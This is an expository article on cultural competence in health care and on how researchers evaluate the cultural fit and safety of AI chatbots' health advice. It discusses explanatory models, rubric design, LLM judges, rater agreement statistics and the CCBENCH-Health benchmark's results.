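# Cultural competence as a criterion for judging health-related AI output

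## Cultural competence in health care and the terms used to judge AI by it

Cultural competence in health care is the ability to give effective care to people whose values, beliefs and ways of describing illness differ. The term became established in American children's mental health services in the late 1980s, and hospitals, medical schools and psychiatric associations later adopted it as a standard for their staff. Researchers now apply it to health advice from AI systems. People ask a chatbot about a pain or a low mood in the words their family would use, and a medically sound answer can still be based on a misreading of those words or include advice they would never follow.

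Nepali, for example, has no single word for depression as English speakers and their doctors understand it, according to *Detection of depression in low resource settings* (Kohrt, Luitel and colleagues, 2016). People instead talk about heart-mind problems (*manko samasya*), which affect emotion and memory. Nepalis regard these as commonplace and attach little stigma to them. They attach heavy stigma to brain-mind problems (*dimaagko samasya*), which affect reasoning and social conduct. Psychosis is the typical example.

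Kohrt and colleagues asked 125 patients at rural clinics in southern Nepal whether they had had heart-mind problems in the past two weeks. Counsellors then gave each patient a standard diagnostic interview and found 17 with depression. Sixteen of those 17 had said yes to heart-mind problems, but so had 79 of the 108 patients without depression. Translating the phrase as "depression" would therefore have been wrong for about five in six of the patients who said yes. The question was still worth asking because it identified nearly every case of depression, although with only 17 cases the true share could be as low as 70 per cent.

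The team found a way to use the phrase "heart-mind problems" without having to translate it. A health worker would first ask patients whether they have heart-mind problems and whether these interfere with daily life, and would give the full nine-question depression questionnaire only to those who said yes to both. On the study's figures, this would cut the number of full questionnaires from 125 to 59 and still find 15 of the 17 depressed patients.

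### Disease, illness and the patient's own account

In *Culture, Illness, and Care*, Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good (1978) distinguished disease from illness, two words that most people use interchangeably. They defined disease as a malfunction of biological or psychological processes, which a doctor diagnoses. Illness is the sick person's experience, including how they notice and name the discomfort, how their family interprets it, and what it stops them from doing. A person can have either without the other.

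One of their patients was a 33-year-old Cantonese-speaking man who came to a Boston hospital with tiredness, dizziness, back pain and weight loss. His psychiatrist diagnosed depression, but the patient and his family called it "wind" and "not enough blood", and he attributed it to overindulgence with prostitutes on a trip to Hong Kong. He accepted psychiatric care only after the staff agreed to give him medication, and all his symptoms went away on antidepressants. He remained sure that he had never had a mental illness and suggested that antidepressants might work against wind.

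Kleinman also followed 12 people who had sought treatment at a healing shrine in Taiwan. Ten called the treatment effective, although four of those ten had improved slightly or not at all, and one of the four had become considerably worse. The two who called it a failure had a kidney infection and severe depression. Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good concluded that the healer had treated the patients' illness but not their disease. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that health advice should not be judged only by asking recipients whether it helped.

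An explanatory model is a person's own account of what an illness is, what caused it and what should be done. In *Patients and Healers in the Context of Culture*, Kleinman listed five things it may cover: the cause, how and when the symptoms began, what is happening in the body, the expected course of the illness, and the treatment. Doctors have explanatory models too, and theirs usually cover most of the five. Patients' models cover whatever matters most to them, are often vague, and can change. Kleinman distinguished these accounts from general beliefs about health. A woman may believe that ghosts can make people ill and still think overwork caused her current headache, so someone has to ask her for her explanatory model rather than infer it from her nationality.

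Kleinman suggested starting with open questions and, if those drew little response, moving to a list of eight. These cover what the patient calls the problem; what caused it and why it started when it did; what it does inside the body; how bad it is and how long it will last; what the patient fears most; what difficulties it has caused; and what treatment the patient expects and with what result. People tend to withhold these accounts in a clinic because they fear ridicule, so the clinician has to show real interest and sometimes persist.

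The answers can surprise a doctor even when the patient comes from the majority culture. Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good describe a 60-year-old white Protestant woman in Boston, recovering from heart failure, who kept making herself vomit and urinating in her bed. The ward called in a psychiatrist, who asked her why. She had been told by her doctors that she had "water in the lungs", and she was trying to drain it. Her husband and father were plumbers, and she pictured pipes running from the chest to the mouth and the urethra. She stopped after seeing a few diagrams.

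Once both accounts have been stated, the doctor compares them and negotiates with the patient. If a patient will take an antibiotic but also wants to wear an amulet, the doctor can leave the amulet alone. A patient who thinks of penicillin as a "hot" remedy, wrong for a "hot" disease, may refuse it. The doctor must then "neutralise" the drug in the patient's terms or argue against the belief, which is very hard, according to the paper. The penicillin is medically correct either way, but it lacks acceptability, meaning that the person addressed would actually take the advice.

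Kleinman proposed a score for the distance between two explanatory models. Each of the five matters gets 0 if patient and doctor agree, 1 for a minor discrepancy and 2 for a major one, for a total between 0 and 10. If the patient blames a ghost and the doctor blames an infection, they score 2 on cause. If one blames a virus and the other a bacterium, they score 1. Scoring before and after a consultation gives a rough idea of whether it brought the two models closer.

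An explanatory model belongs to one person and one episode, whereas an idiom of distress, such as "heart-mind problems", is a culturally shared way of expressing suffering that may have no direct psychiatric equivalent. Kaiser and Weaver, in *Culture-bound syndromes, idioms of distress, and cultural concepts of distress*, credit the anthropologist Mark Nichter with introducing the term "idiom of distress" in 1981. An idiom can also be a gesture or a bodily complaint. *Still Standing Inside*, a study of trauma among Khoekhoegowab speakers in Namibia, contrasts idioms, which carry personal and social context, with psychiatric diagnoses, which researchers design to be technical and free of that context.

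The same idiom can describe a passing mood or a serious disorder. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (Kandala, Kandala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Hindi word *ghabraahat*, which speakers commonly use for transient stress but which may indicate anxiety if the feeling persists. Nepal's pattern of many false alarms and few misses is not a general rule. Kohrt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which idioms identified only 61 per cent of people with depression and correctly ruled it out in 78 per cent of those without it.

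The Cultural Formulation Interview made this kind of questioning a standard psychiatric tool. It appears in the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, and has 16 questions with optional follow-ups. *Culture hidden in plain sight* (2026), a study of clinicians who have used it, describes its four domains: how the patient defines the problem; its perceived causes, context and sources of support; how the patient has coped and sought help before; and what they want from care now. The American Psychiatric Association's *Cultural Formulation*, the manual chapter that presents the interview, defines culture broadly to include religion, family structure and moral systems, and treats it as changeable. Aggarwal and Lewis-Fernández, in *An Introduction to the Cultural Formulation Interview*, recommend a cultural formulation for every patient, because age, class, gender and occupation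 affect care even when doctor and patient share an ethnic background.

### Competence, humility and safety

The most quoted definition of cultural competence comes from a 1989 monograph by Terry Cross and colleagues on American services for minority children with severe emotional disturbance. It defines cultural competence as a set of behaviours, attitudes and policies that fit together and allow an agency, or the professionals in it, to work effectively across cultures. Cross and colleagues were as concerned with institutions as with individuals, and they placed agencies on a scale from cultural destructiveness, through "blindness" (treating everyone identically and believing that to be fair), to proficiency.

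Joseph Betancourt and colleagues brought cultural competence into general medicine in 2003 as a way to reduce racial and ethnic gaps in health. They sorted the obstacles into three levels and called for a remedy at each. Organisational obstacles include a leadership and workforce that do not resemble the patients, structural obstacles include a shortage of interpreters, and clinical obstacles arise between doctor and patient.

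*EPA guidance on cultural competence training* (Schouler-Ocak, Zielke and colleagues, 2026), written for the European Psychiatric Association, defines cultural competence as the ability to recognise and sensitively address cultural factors between therapist and patient, including the therapist's own values and privileges. Actual courses are narrower than this definition. The guidance cites a review of 37 training programmes for mental health staff, of which 65 per cent dealt with race or ethnicity, about 14 per cent with socioeconomic status, and just over half with discrimination and prejudice.

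Cultural humility is the view that a carer should keep asking questions and learning from each patient instead of claiming mastery of a culture. Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García, two American physicians, proposed it in 1998. They objected to the word "competence" because it suggested a body of knowledge that a doctor could finish learning. They wanted doctors to practise lifelong self-examination and pay attention to the imbalance of power between doctor and patient.

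Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, likewise criticized training that reduces culture to lists of what "the Chinese" or "the Mexicans" believe. Their example is a Mexican man in California, himself HIV positive, who was not bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly. The clinicians attributed this to Mexican ideas about illness. An anthropologist who talked to him found that he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely. He drove a bus for very low pay, often late at night, and had no time to come. The clinicians had made an unsupported attribution, explaining a person's problem by his group when he had not connected the two. Kleinman and Benson had also watched clinicians record a patient's explanatory model as if it were a blood pressure reading and then stop talking to the patient.

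Lists of beliefs also hide disagreement within a group. When Kohrt and colleagues tested the depression questionnaire in Nepal, a focus group of high-caste men said health workers should not ask about suicide because only mad people think of it. The women's groups and the men from low castes and ethnic minorities called the question acceptable and important, and the researchers kept it. A designer who had consulted only the high-caste men would have dropped the question out of respect for Nepali culture.

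Cultural safety comes from Māori nursing in New Zealand, where Irihapeti Ramsden and other nurses developed it from the late 1980s. Under this standard, the people receiving care, not the provider, judge whether the care is safe for them, with attention to power. A well-informed and courteous provider can therefore still fail to meet it. Ramsden objected to approaches that taught nurses about Māori customs but left out colonisation and the nurse's own position, and then let the nurse decide whether the care had been good.

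Under the US federal standards for Culturally and Linguistically Appropriate Services (CLAS), health organisations should fit care to patients' health beliefs, preferred language and health literacy, and offer free language help. They should also have suitable leadership, staff training and data collection. All these standards assume human carers and the institutions they work in, and people disagree about how much of them can be required of a machine.

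### Language models and how researchers score them

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A chatbot is a product built around such a model, and the text a user types into it is called a prompt. The model's words are usually chosen partly at random from the likely options, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and careful researchers submit each prompt more than once.

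A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so researchers can give many models the same test. Multiple-choice medical exams are convenient because a computer can mark them against an answer key, but there is no such key for scoring replies to a man who complains of wind and not enough blood.

Researchers score open answers of that sort against a rubric, a list of criteria that are sometimes weighted. A hypothetical rubric for his message might give three points for urging a medical examination for the weight loss, two for asking what he means by wind, and one for asking which herbs he takes, and deduct two for telling him that his belief is nonsense. With these weights, an answer that urges an examination but asks nothing about wind or the herbs still gets half the available points.

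Doctors are expensive, and members of the community in question may be hard to recruit, so researchers often use an LLM judge to apply the rubric. This is a large language model (LLM) that receives a question, another model's answer and the rubric, and returns a score. It can score thousands of answers in the time a doctor needs for a few dozen. But it was probably trained on much the same text as the model under test and may overlook the same things, so researchers who rely on one should report how closely its scores match those of people.

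### Measuring agreement between raters

Suppose two raters, each either a person or an LLM judge, score ten answers for cultural competence on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 or more is a pass.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second rater | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

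Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the raters give the same verdict. Both raters pass answers 1 to 7 and fail answer 10, so they agree on eight of the ten, or 80 per cent. If agreement means giving exactly the same mark, the figure falls to 40 per cent.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce. Each rater passed eight answers out of ten. Two people who handed out passes at that rate without reading anything would both pass an answer 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68 per cent of answers. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

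(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb calls 0.375 only "fair", even though the raw agreement is 80 per cent. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is widest when nearly every answer passes, because chance agreement is then very high. Raters can also agree and both be wrong. Two doctors who both took "heart-mind problems" to mean depression would agree on every patient who used the phrase but, going by the Nepali figures, would misjudge most of them.

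Correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and is about 0.79 for the marks in the table. It does not show whether one rater is stricter than the other. If the second rater had given every answer one point less than the first did, the correlation would be 1, even though the two would have disagreed on every mark and the second would have failed three answers that the first had passed.

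## What the criterion could require of an AI answer

Raters cannot use a rubric for cultural competence until it defines what an answer must do. Standards written for clinicians and institutions do not apply directly, because a chatbot's answer is only text.

Bhatt and Diaz (2024) made an early attempt to apply the term "cultural competence" to language models in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*. They took the term from communication research, which separates knowledge of a culture from skill in using that knowledge with someone who belongs to it. Earlier tests mostly covered knowledge, with quiz questions about etiquette, values or food. Bhatt and Diaz call those tests intrinsic. An extrinsic test examines what a model writes when it does a task for a user.

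One study put each of 193 nationalities into otherwise identical prompts to explain a topic or write a children's story, and collected almost four million outputs from six models. The wording varied more between nationalities than between repeated runs for the same nationality, so the models were responding to the nationality. Some of the changes were useful. An explanation of "legislature" for an Indian reader named the two houses of the Indian parliament. Others were closer to decoration, such as an American boy called Tommy finding an apple and an Indian boy called Raj playing near a mango tree.

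Bhatt and Diaz also ranked countries by how similar the outputs for them were and by how similar their people's values were in two international surveys. The two rankings matched only weakly. This result supports few conclusions, because the models are now several generations old and an explanation of inertia should not vary with people's values. The stories matter more here. A model can add local details when asked, so a change of wording is not enough to show competence.

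### Five readings of one question

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) includes the example question "I have low BP [blood pressure]. Can I fast for Shivratri?" Shivratri is a Hindu festival in honour of the god Shiva, and many people fast for it. The researchers wrote the question after interviewing five Indian health organisations for Samiksha, a community-based test of health chatbots.

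An answer could be culturally competent in at least five senses. It could get the facts about the festival right, understand what the person means by "low BP", accommodate the wish to fast, ask before assuming anything, or satisfy the people who keep the fast. For each sense, the table gives hypothetical good and bad answers. Their medical advice is general because the right advice depends on the person's health.

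| Reading | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "People keep this fast in different ways. Some take no food or water, and others have fruit and milk. Check with a doctor first, above all if yours is a strict fast." | "Eat a full meal before dawn and break the Shivratri fast at sunset, as in Ramadan." |
| Illness language | "Did someone measure your blood pressure, or do you feel weak and dizzy? If you are dizzy, ask a doctor to find out why before you fast." | "You have hypotension. Here is a fasting plan for hypotension." |
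| Accommodation | "If the fast matters to you, ask your doctor whether a lighter one, with fruit, milk and water, would be safe. Stop if you feel faint." | "Fasting is unhealthy. Skip it and eat normally." |
| Asking | "Do you want to fast this year, and how strictly? Do you take any medicines? Please hold off on a strict fast until you have spoken to a doctor." | "As a Hindu wife you will be fasting for your husband, so here is a plan." |
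| Accountability | "A doctor and people who keep this fast checked this advice: see a health worker before you fast. If it does not suit you, tell us and they will review it." | "Our company certifies this advice as culturally safe for all Hindus. You may fast." |

Under the knowledge reading, an answer passes if its cultural facts are correct and relevant to the decision, such as how strict the fast is rather than the legend behind the festival. An answer fails if it gets the customs wrong or leaves out one that would change the advice. If a rubric simply counted cultural references, a developer could game it by adding a festival greeting and a line about Shiva to the advice that anyone with low blood pressure would get.

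"Low BP" may mean a number that a nurse wrote down or be the person's way of describing weakness and dizziness. An answer passes the illness-language reading only if it finds out which is meant or gives advice that holds for both. It fails if it turns the phrase straight into a diagnosis, the same mistake a translator would make by rendering Nepal's "heart-mind problems" as depression. It also fails if it dismisses the phrase as folk talk, since the person may have a measured condition. Developers could game this reading by giving a model a glossary of local phrases and their medical equivalents. The model would do well on a test built from the same list but misread everyone who used a phrase differently.

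Accommodation means changing an answer to fit a preference the person has shown. CCBENCH-Health, a benchmark in which models must infer the cultural preferences of simulated patients, largely tests this reading. An answer passes if it keeps as much of what the person wants as is safe, and fails if it ignores the preference or lectures the person about it. The easiest way to score well is to agree with everything. "Of course you can fast" accommodates the wish completely and would get full marks under a rubric with no other criterion.

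The organisations that Hamna and colleagues interviewed wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for details that people often leave out of a first message. However, the researchers scored single replies on four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. None of these explicitly rewards asking questions, and a reply made up of three good questions might lose marks for not addressing the query. If cultural competence is read as asking, such a reply passes if the person's answers would change the advice. A reply fails if it fills the gaps with assumptions or asks so much that the person gives up. A model could game the test by ending every reply with "Could you tell me more about your background?" and then ignoring the person's answer, which only a test with a second turn would detect.

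Under the accountability reading, an answer passes only if the people it addresses could reject it and the developer would then change it. It fails if only the developer has approved it. The wording of an answer can't show whether it passes, because any chatbot can print the sentence about a doctor and people who keep the fast, even if they never saw the advice. Companies can game this reading by choosing a friendly panel, or by consulting a critical one after the product is on sale.

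### Where the readings disagree

Suggesting a lighter fast may be the most useful answer in the table for someone set on fasting, but this person has not said that they want to fast. They may be hoping for a medical reason to skip it that a mother-in-law will accept, and the accommodating answer would then add to the pressure on them. Asking what they want would reveal this, but someone who wanted advice and got questions may close the app and fast anyway.

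Accommodation and accountability conflict when a person wants something their community disapproves of. The organisations told Hamna and colleagues that answers should take account of family and social circumstances rather than treat each user in isolation. But another example question on the researchers' list comes from a patient whose gynaecologist tells her mother everything, and who wants to change doctors without awkwardness. An answer that deferred to her family would fail her, even though a panel of mothers might approve it.

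People within a community also disagree about what makes a good answer. One organisation favoured reassuring answers even if they were slightly optimistic, and another wanted complete facts with references. Community health workers tended to prefer short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer and more comforting ones. A developer who reports that "the community" approved an answer should therefore say who was asked.

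One reply can satisfy several readings of the criterion by advising against a strict fast for now, asking whether the person wants to fast and what they mean by "low BP", and mentioning that lighter fasts exist. The disagreements return when researchers turn these readings into a score, because they must decide how many points to give a good question relative to a correct fact.

### Lists of traits and differences within a group

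Kleinman and Benson complained that nobody could define cultural competence precisely enough to use it in training. They objected to lists of traits such as "Chinese eat pork, Jews don't." Millions of Chinese people are vegetarians or Muslims who avoid pork, and some Jews, including one of the two writers, love it. *Cultural Competence Reexamined* adds that such lists can put the blame for poor health on the patient's culture, while imbalances of power and medicine's own culture go unnoticed. Jenks (2011) calls this a long-standing complaint among anthropologists.

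The objection is most damaging to the knowledge reading. It also applies to accommodation if a model guesses a preference from someone's name. Although a model may rely on facts about a culture instead of asking the person, those facts can also show it what to ask. A model that didn't know how Shivratri fasts vary would have no reason to ask whether a particular person's fast allows water. Kleinman and Benson accept that culture is crucial to diagnosis and treatment. In their interview, the clinician first asks whether ethnicity matters to the patient, and also asks what the patient calls the problem, not what Mexicans call it. For clinicians without time for all six steps, they reduce the interview to one question: what matters most to you in this illness and its treatment?

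A chatbot can ask what matters to a person, but this would probably not satisfy Kleinman and Benson, who regard finding that out as a commitment to the person and not as a technical skill. If they are right, a machine may never be competent in their sense. People can still judge whether its answers serve those who receive them, which is the narrower question here.

Asking about culture can also do harm. Kleinman and Benson warn that patients may find attention to their cultural difference intrusive and feel singled out. A person with a broken wrist does not usually need a question about religion. This is a reason for the criterion to reward only questions whose answers could change the advice.

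Differences within a group are a harder problem for anyone building a test. Kleinman and Benson list age, gender, class, religion, politics and personality as sources of such differences. One response is to use smaller groups. *Common to Whom?* (2026) studies customs within India region by region, including the fasting or special clothing that precedes a pilgrimage. This is better than asking what Indians do, but people within a region also differ. Suppose that 70 per cent of people in a district have fruit and milk during the Shivratri fast. A model that assumes every user there does so will be wrong about three in ten. A more precise percentage would not help those users, but the model could ask them in one sentence what they have during the fast.

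### Respect for beliefs and medical safety

Critics may also object that respect for beliefs justifies bad medical advice. Indian users who wrote questions for Hamna and colleagues asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue and how to control diabetes without tablets. If accommodating users' beliefs were the only criterion, the best answer about diabetes would be the one that most helped the person avoid treatment.

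Accommodation often changes the wording or form of care without changing the medical treatment. Kleinman and Benson describe Miss Lin, a 24-year-old Chinese student in the United States with palpitations, dizziness and headaches. A psychiatrist diagnosed a mixture of depression and anxiety. She improved over six weeks on antidepressants and therapy, but then dropped out of treatment and refused all further contact. A cousin was in hospital with a chronic mental illness, and the stigma in her family was so strong that she could not accept a psychiatric label. She said that people in China would call her condition neurasthenia or a stress-related condition. On an anthropologist's advice, the clinicians approached her again using those terms.

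Miss Lin had already heard the diagnosis, so the new label hid nothing from her. Kleinman and Benson call the case unsettled, so it is evidence that a change of words can reopen treatment, but not that the treatment then succeeds. Tradition and medicine sometimes agree. Another of the Indian questions came from a family whose older women wanted a baby breastfed immediately after birth, as standard guidance recommends for healthy newborns, but the hospital's doctors prevented it.

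Some people with diabetes may have no safe way to do without the tablets. Safety must then come first, but an average score can hide a safety failure. Ruíz Núñez (2026) has proposed a framework that avoids this problem for AI answers to cancer patients' questions about nutrition. It is non-compensatory, meaning that high marks on one dimension cannot make up for low marks on another. Its five separate dimensions are scientific and clinical appropriateness, safety, communication and usefulness, transparency, and the robustness of the system. A serious safety concern raises a flag that acts as a veto and is not included in any average. Cultural fit is not one of the five dimensions, but the same reasoning applies to it.

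Suppose a rubric marks safety and cultural fit out of 10 and gives safety 70 per cent of the weight:

Score = 0.7 × safety + 0.3 × cultural fit

With safety weighted at 70% and fit at 30%, a warm, well-informed answer that encourages a dangerous fast can outscore a safe answer that tells the person to forget about religion. The first gets 4 for safety and 10 for fit, a score of 5.8, and the second gets 8 and 0, a score of 5.6. A higher weight for safety would reverse this result, but as long as fit has any weight, some dangerous answer can beat a safer one. A non-compensatory rule would instead pass an answer only if it had no safety flag and reached a minimum on each dimension, say 6 for safety and 5 for fit. Both answers would then fail, and the developer could see why.

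Another reason to keep cultural fit out of the total score is that it makes an unsafe answer more harmful, because people are more likely to follow advice that suits them. If one person in five would follow a clumsy answer and four in five would follow a fitting one, the same dangerous mistake does four times as much harm in the fitting answer. Cultural fit should not earn points that offset this danger.

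Studies of AI diet advice have begun to report safety separately from overall quality. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* tested nine models in Turkish and English on 76 invented patients, and reported safety-critical flags separately from how much of a checklist each answer covered. *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* examined diet plans for a hormonal disorder. All six plans from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lowest-rated model, met the study's criteria for too little energy. Plans from higher-rated models also carried some risk.

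A veto can do harm if the flags are too broad. If every answer that allows any kind of fast is flagged, the only answer left is "do not fast", and people who intend to fast anyway will get no advice on doing it more safely. Requiring a minimum cultural fit guards against this, because a safe answer that nobody would follow also fails. Ruíz Núñez offers the framework as a proposal for others to validate, so it is not yet known whether experts would agree on which answers to flag.

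### Who can certify an answer

The recipients of care decide whether it is culturally safe, so a developer cannot establish that its own chatbot is culturally safe, even if the chatbot scores highly on the developer's rubric. Hafez, Pacho and colleagues (2026) make a broader form of this argument in *Decolonising global health evaluations*, asking who has the power to define valid knowledge and decide what counts as valuable. They also warn against tokenism and acknowledge that neither their team nor its advisory group included an Indigenous scholar.

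By this argument, developers cannot certify their own AI as culturally competent, but their tests are still useful because they can reveal failures. A developer does not need a community panel to reject an answer that applies the rules of Ramadan to Shivratri.

Recipients cannot judge every aspect of an answer. The Indian raters who worked with Hamna and colleagues found accuracy hard to judge, even when the researchers wanted only a general impression. They were more confident about clarity and relevance. Hamna and colleagues concluded that experts need a separate rubric for accuracy and safety. A sensible division would give clinicians a veto over medical safety, recipients a veto over cultural fit, and the developer no veto over either.

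### How clinicians' own competence is measured

Medical schools have rarely applied that standard to their own students. *Cultural competence in United States medical education* (Swami, Lewsey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 77 medical-school programmes, 65 of which reported an evaluation. Students rated themselves in 83 per cent of those 65 programmes, and someone else assessed them in 68 per cent. Only four (6.2 per cent) involved patients, including actors from the relevant cultural group who played patients.

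Of the 65 programmes, 52 reported achieving all their aims. Of these 52, 35 per cent relied on self-evaluation alone, compared with 17 per cent of the programmes that reported partial success. The difference is consistent with self-evaluation overstating success, but the comparison is weak because only six programmes reported partial success.

Researchers have done little to check the questionnaires themselves. *Self-administered instruments to measure cultural competence of health professionals* (2007) found 45 instruments, 32 of them self-assessments and 13 written exams. Only six of the 45 had evidence of being both reliable, meaning they give consistent results, and valid, meaning they measure what they are supposed to measure.

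Balachandran, Karuveettil and Janakiram (2022) give a more recent example in *Development and validation of cultural competence assessment tool for healthcare professionals, India*. They considered existing scales a poor fit for India's cultural diversity and its several systems of medicine, so they wrote new statements for health workers to agree or disagree with. Among 290 respondents, the statements had an internal consistency of 0.73 out of a maximum of 1. This means that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with related ones, but it does not show that their patients would call them competent.

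People also tend to give answers that make them look good. *Cultural competency of GP trainees and GP trainers*, a survey of family doctors, acknowledges this and notes that self-reports are only weakly associated with observers' ratings. *Cultural Competence Interventions in European Healthcare* found that most of the tools in its studies were self-reports, which do not reliably predict what clinicians do. Researchers can observe clinicians instead. In *The Cultural Competence of Health Care Professionals*, Prescott-Clements, Schuwirth and colleagues trained 76 people, watched them four months later in scenarios with actors playing patients, and compared them with a control group. AI output is much easier to observe than a consultation. Researchers can put the same question to a model a hundred times and read every reply, so they don't need to ask the model how competent it is.

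It is still uncertain whether culturally competent clinicians have healthier patients. *Cultural competence education for health professionals*, a review of five studies with 337 professionals and 8,400 patients, found some support for training, but the evidence was low-quality. Swami and colleagues cite research in which training had little or no effect on patients' satisfaction or outcomes, but elsewhere in the same article they associate it with better outcomes.

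*Healthcare Professionals' Cultural Competence in Diabetes Care* describes benefits that were often small and faded without reinforcement. In one study, attitudes to cultural safety improved right after training but later fell below their starting level. In another, pharmacist-led training was associated with a fall in Asian patients' average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the previous few months, from 6.9 to 6.7. Among patients with poorly controlled diabetes, it fell from 8.0 to 7.65.

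*Cultural Competence Education for Health Care Professionals* (Raffoul and Lin, 2015) found low-quality evidence that training in patient-centred communication makes patients from minority backgrounds more engaged in their care, while mainly educational programmes appeared ineffective. This evidence is weak and comes from human clinicians, but it favours giving an AI answer more credit for asking a good question than for stating a correct fact about the patient's culture.

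## Simulated patients whose cultural preferences must be inferred

CCBENCH-Health tests whether a language model can infer people's cultural preferences from earlier conversations and accommodate them when they later ask about their health. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a case study for a method that could be used in other fields. Accommodation is only one of the five readings of cultural competence, but the design also guards against stereotyping. Two simulated patients from the same culture can want opposite things, so a model that treats all Afghans alike will fail to accommodate some of them.

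### How the researchers made the patients

The cultural content comes from Mosaica, an Australian publisher of material on cultural diversity. Mosaica's *2026 Product Catalogue* (2026) lists health profiles of nine migrant groups in Australia, written for health and service staff and based on published research and interviews with community members and professionals. Varadarajan and colleagues used six of them: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. They had Google's Gemini condense each profile into norms (behaviours such as keeping to halal food) and the values behind them (such as religious adherence), then checked the results by hand. The number of norms ranges from 13 for the Afghan and Nepali profiles to 20 for the Chinese one.

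Such profiles are a poor guide to any one person. Mosaica's researchers also write the Cultural Atlas, a public website, according to its *Our Process* page. On the site's *About* page, the editors warn against using a profile to form expectations of an individual. They intend the profiles to describe surroundings that a first-generation migrant probably knows, and they consider many of the descriptions less accurate for the next generation.

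CCBENCH-Health deals with part of this problem by giving each patient a random selection of the culture's values. There are ten patients per culture, 60 in all. For each value on the culture's list, a patient gets +1 (holds it) or −1 (does not). The patient's stance on a norm then depends on the average of the values behind it:

Average = sum of the values' scores / number of values

Above zero, the patient follows the norm. Below zero, the patient avoids it, and at exactly zero the patient is neutral.

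The second norm on the Afghan list, for example, is that the person may hesitate to ask questions, disagree or admit they don't understand. This norm is based on two values, so there are four possible cases.

| Respect for authority | Politeness and harmony | Average | Norm state |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Follow |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | Neutral |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | Neutral |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | Avoid |

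A simulated Afghan patient who holds both values stays quiet in front of a doctor, while one who holds neither questions the doctor freely. The researchers do not score neutral norms, which make up nearly 40% of all norms and more than half of the Māori list.

This arithmetic oversimplifies people. A man who respects authority but cares little for politeness might hesitate to question his doctor, yet he counts as neutral. Another Afghan norm, "silent compliance", depends on the same two values and means agreeing to a treatment out of politeness without intending to follow it. Every simulated Afghan who hesitates to ask questions therefore also agrees to treatments insincerely, although a real person could do one without the other.

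For each patient, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 conversations with an AI assistant. Fifteen opened with a line from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and three with a question about health or daily life. Patients show communication norms only through their style, such as saying "yes" to mean "I am listening", but they directly state practices such as deferring to elders. The researchers removed statements like "I am from [country]" but kept greetings such as "Namaste" and remarks such as "I eat halal food". Remarks like the last one state outright what the model is supposed to infer.

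GPT-5.2 also checked the conversations and found that about 95 per cent of the norm states were expressed as intended and that no patient named their culture. Two people checked norms in a sample of 50 conversations. They agreed with each other on every clear case. One agreed with GPT-5.2 79 per cent of the time, and the other 88 per cent.

The test questions are 52 real queries from two online health forums, covering 12 topics from infections to relationships. With 60 patients and 52 questions, each model gives 3,120 answers in each condition. For each patient, GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist with one recommendation for every norm the patient follows or avoids. Checklists average about ten items, from about seven for an Afghan patient to 16 for a Chinese one. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each answer met each recommendation.

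### How the models scored

The researchers report separate rates for the two kinds of norm and combine them in a harmonic mean, which they call the Cultural Competency Score:

Follow rate = items met for norms the patient follows / all items for norms the patient follows

Avoid rate = items met for norms the patient avoids / all items for norms the patient avoids

Score = 2 × follow rate × avoid rate / (follow rate + avoid rate)

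With the conversation history, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 0.065 and an avoid rate of 0.517:

2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / (0.065 + 0.517) = 0.115

When two rates are very unequal, their harmonic mean stays close to the lower one. An ordinary average would have been 0.291 and would have hidden how rarely GPT-5.2 accommodated the norms that patients follow.

Each model answered under four conditions. It received the question alone, the question with the 18 conversations, or the conversations plus an instruction to identify cultural cues step by step and adapt the advice to them. In the fourth condition, its standing instructions stated the patient's norms outright. GPT-5.2's results were:

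| Condition | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.035 | 0.473 | 0.036 |
| With conversations | 0.065 | 0.517 | 0.115 |
| With conversations and step-by-step instruction | 0.103 | 0.525 | 0.172 |
| Norms stated outright | 0.222 | 0.509 | 0.309 |

The other models' scores were mostly lower:

| Model | Question alone | With conversations | Step by step | Norms stated |
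|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.172 | 0.318 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0.255 |
| Llama 90B | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.185 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.019 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.009 |

Qwen's last two scores probably have little to do with culture. Varadarajan and colleagues report that, when given extra context, it produced long reasoning and then no answer in about half of cases. Their description of the experiment lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one of the five models, but the results are for DeepSeek-R1 instead.

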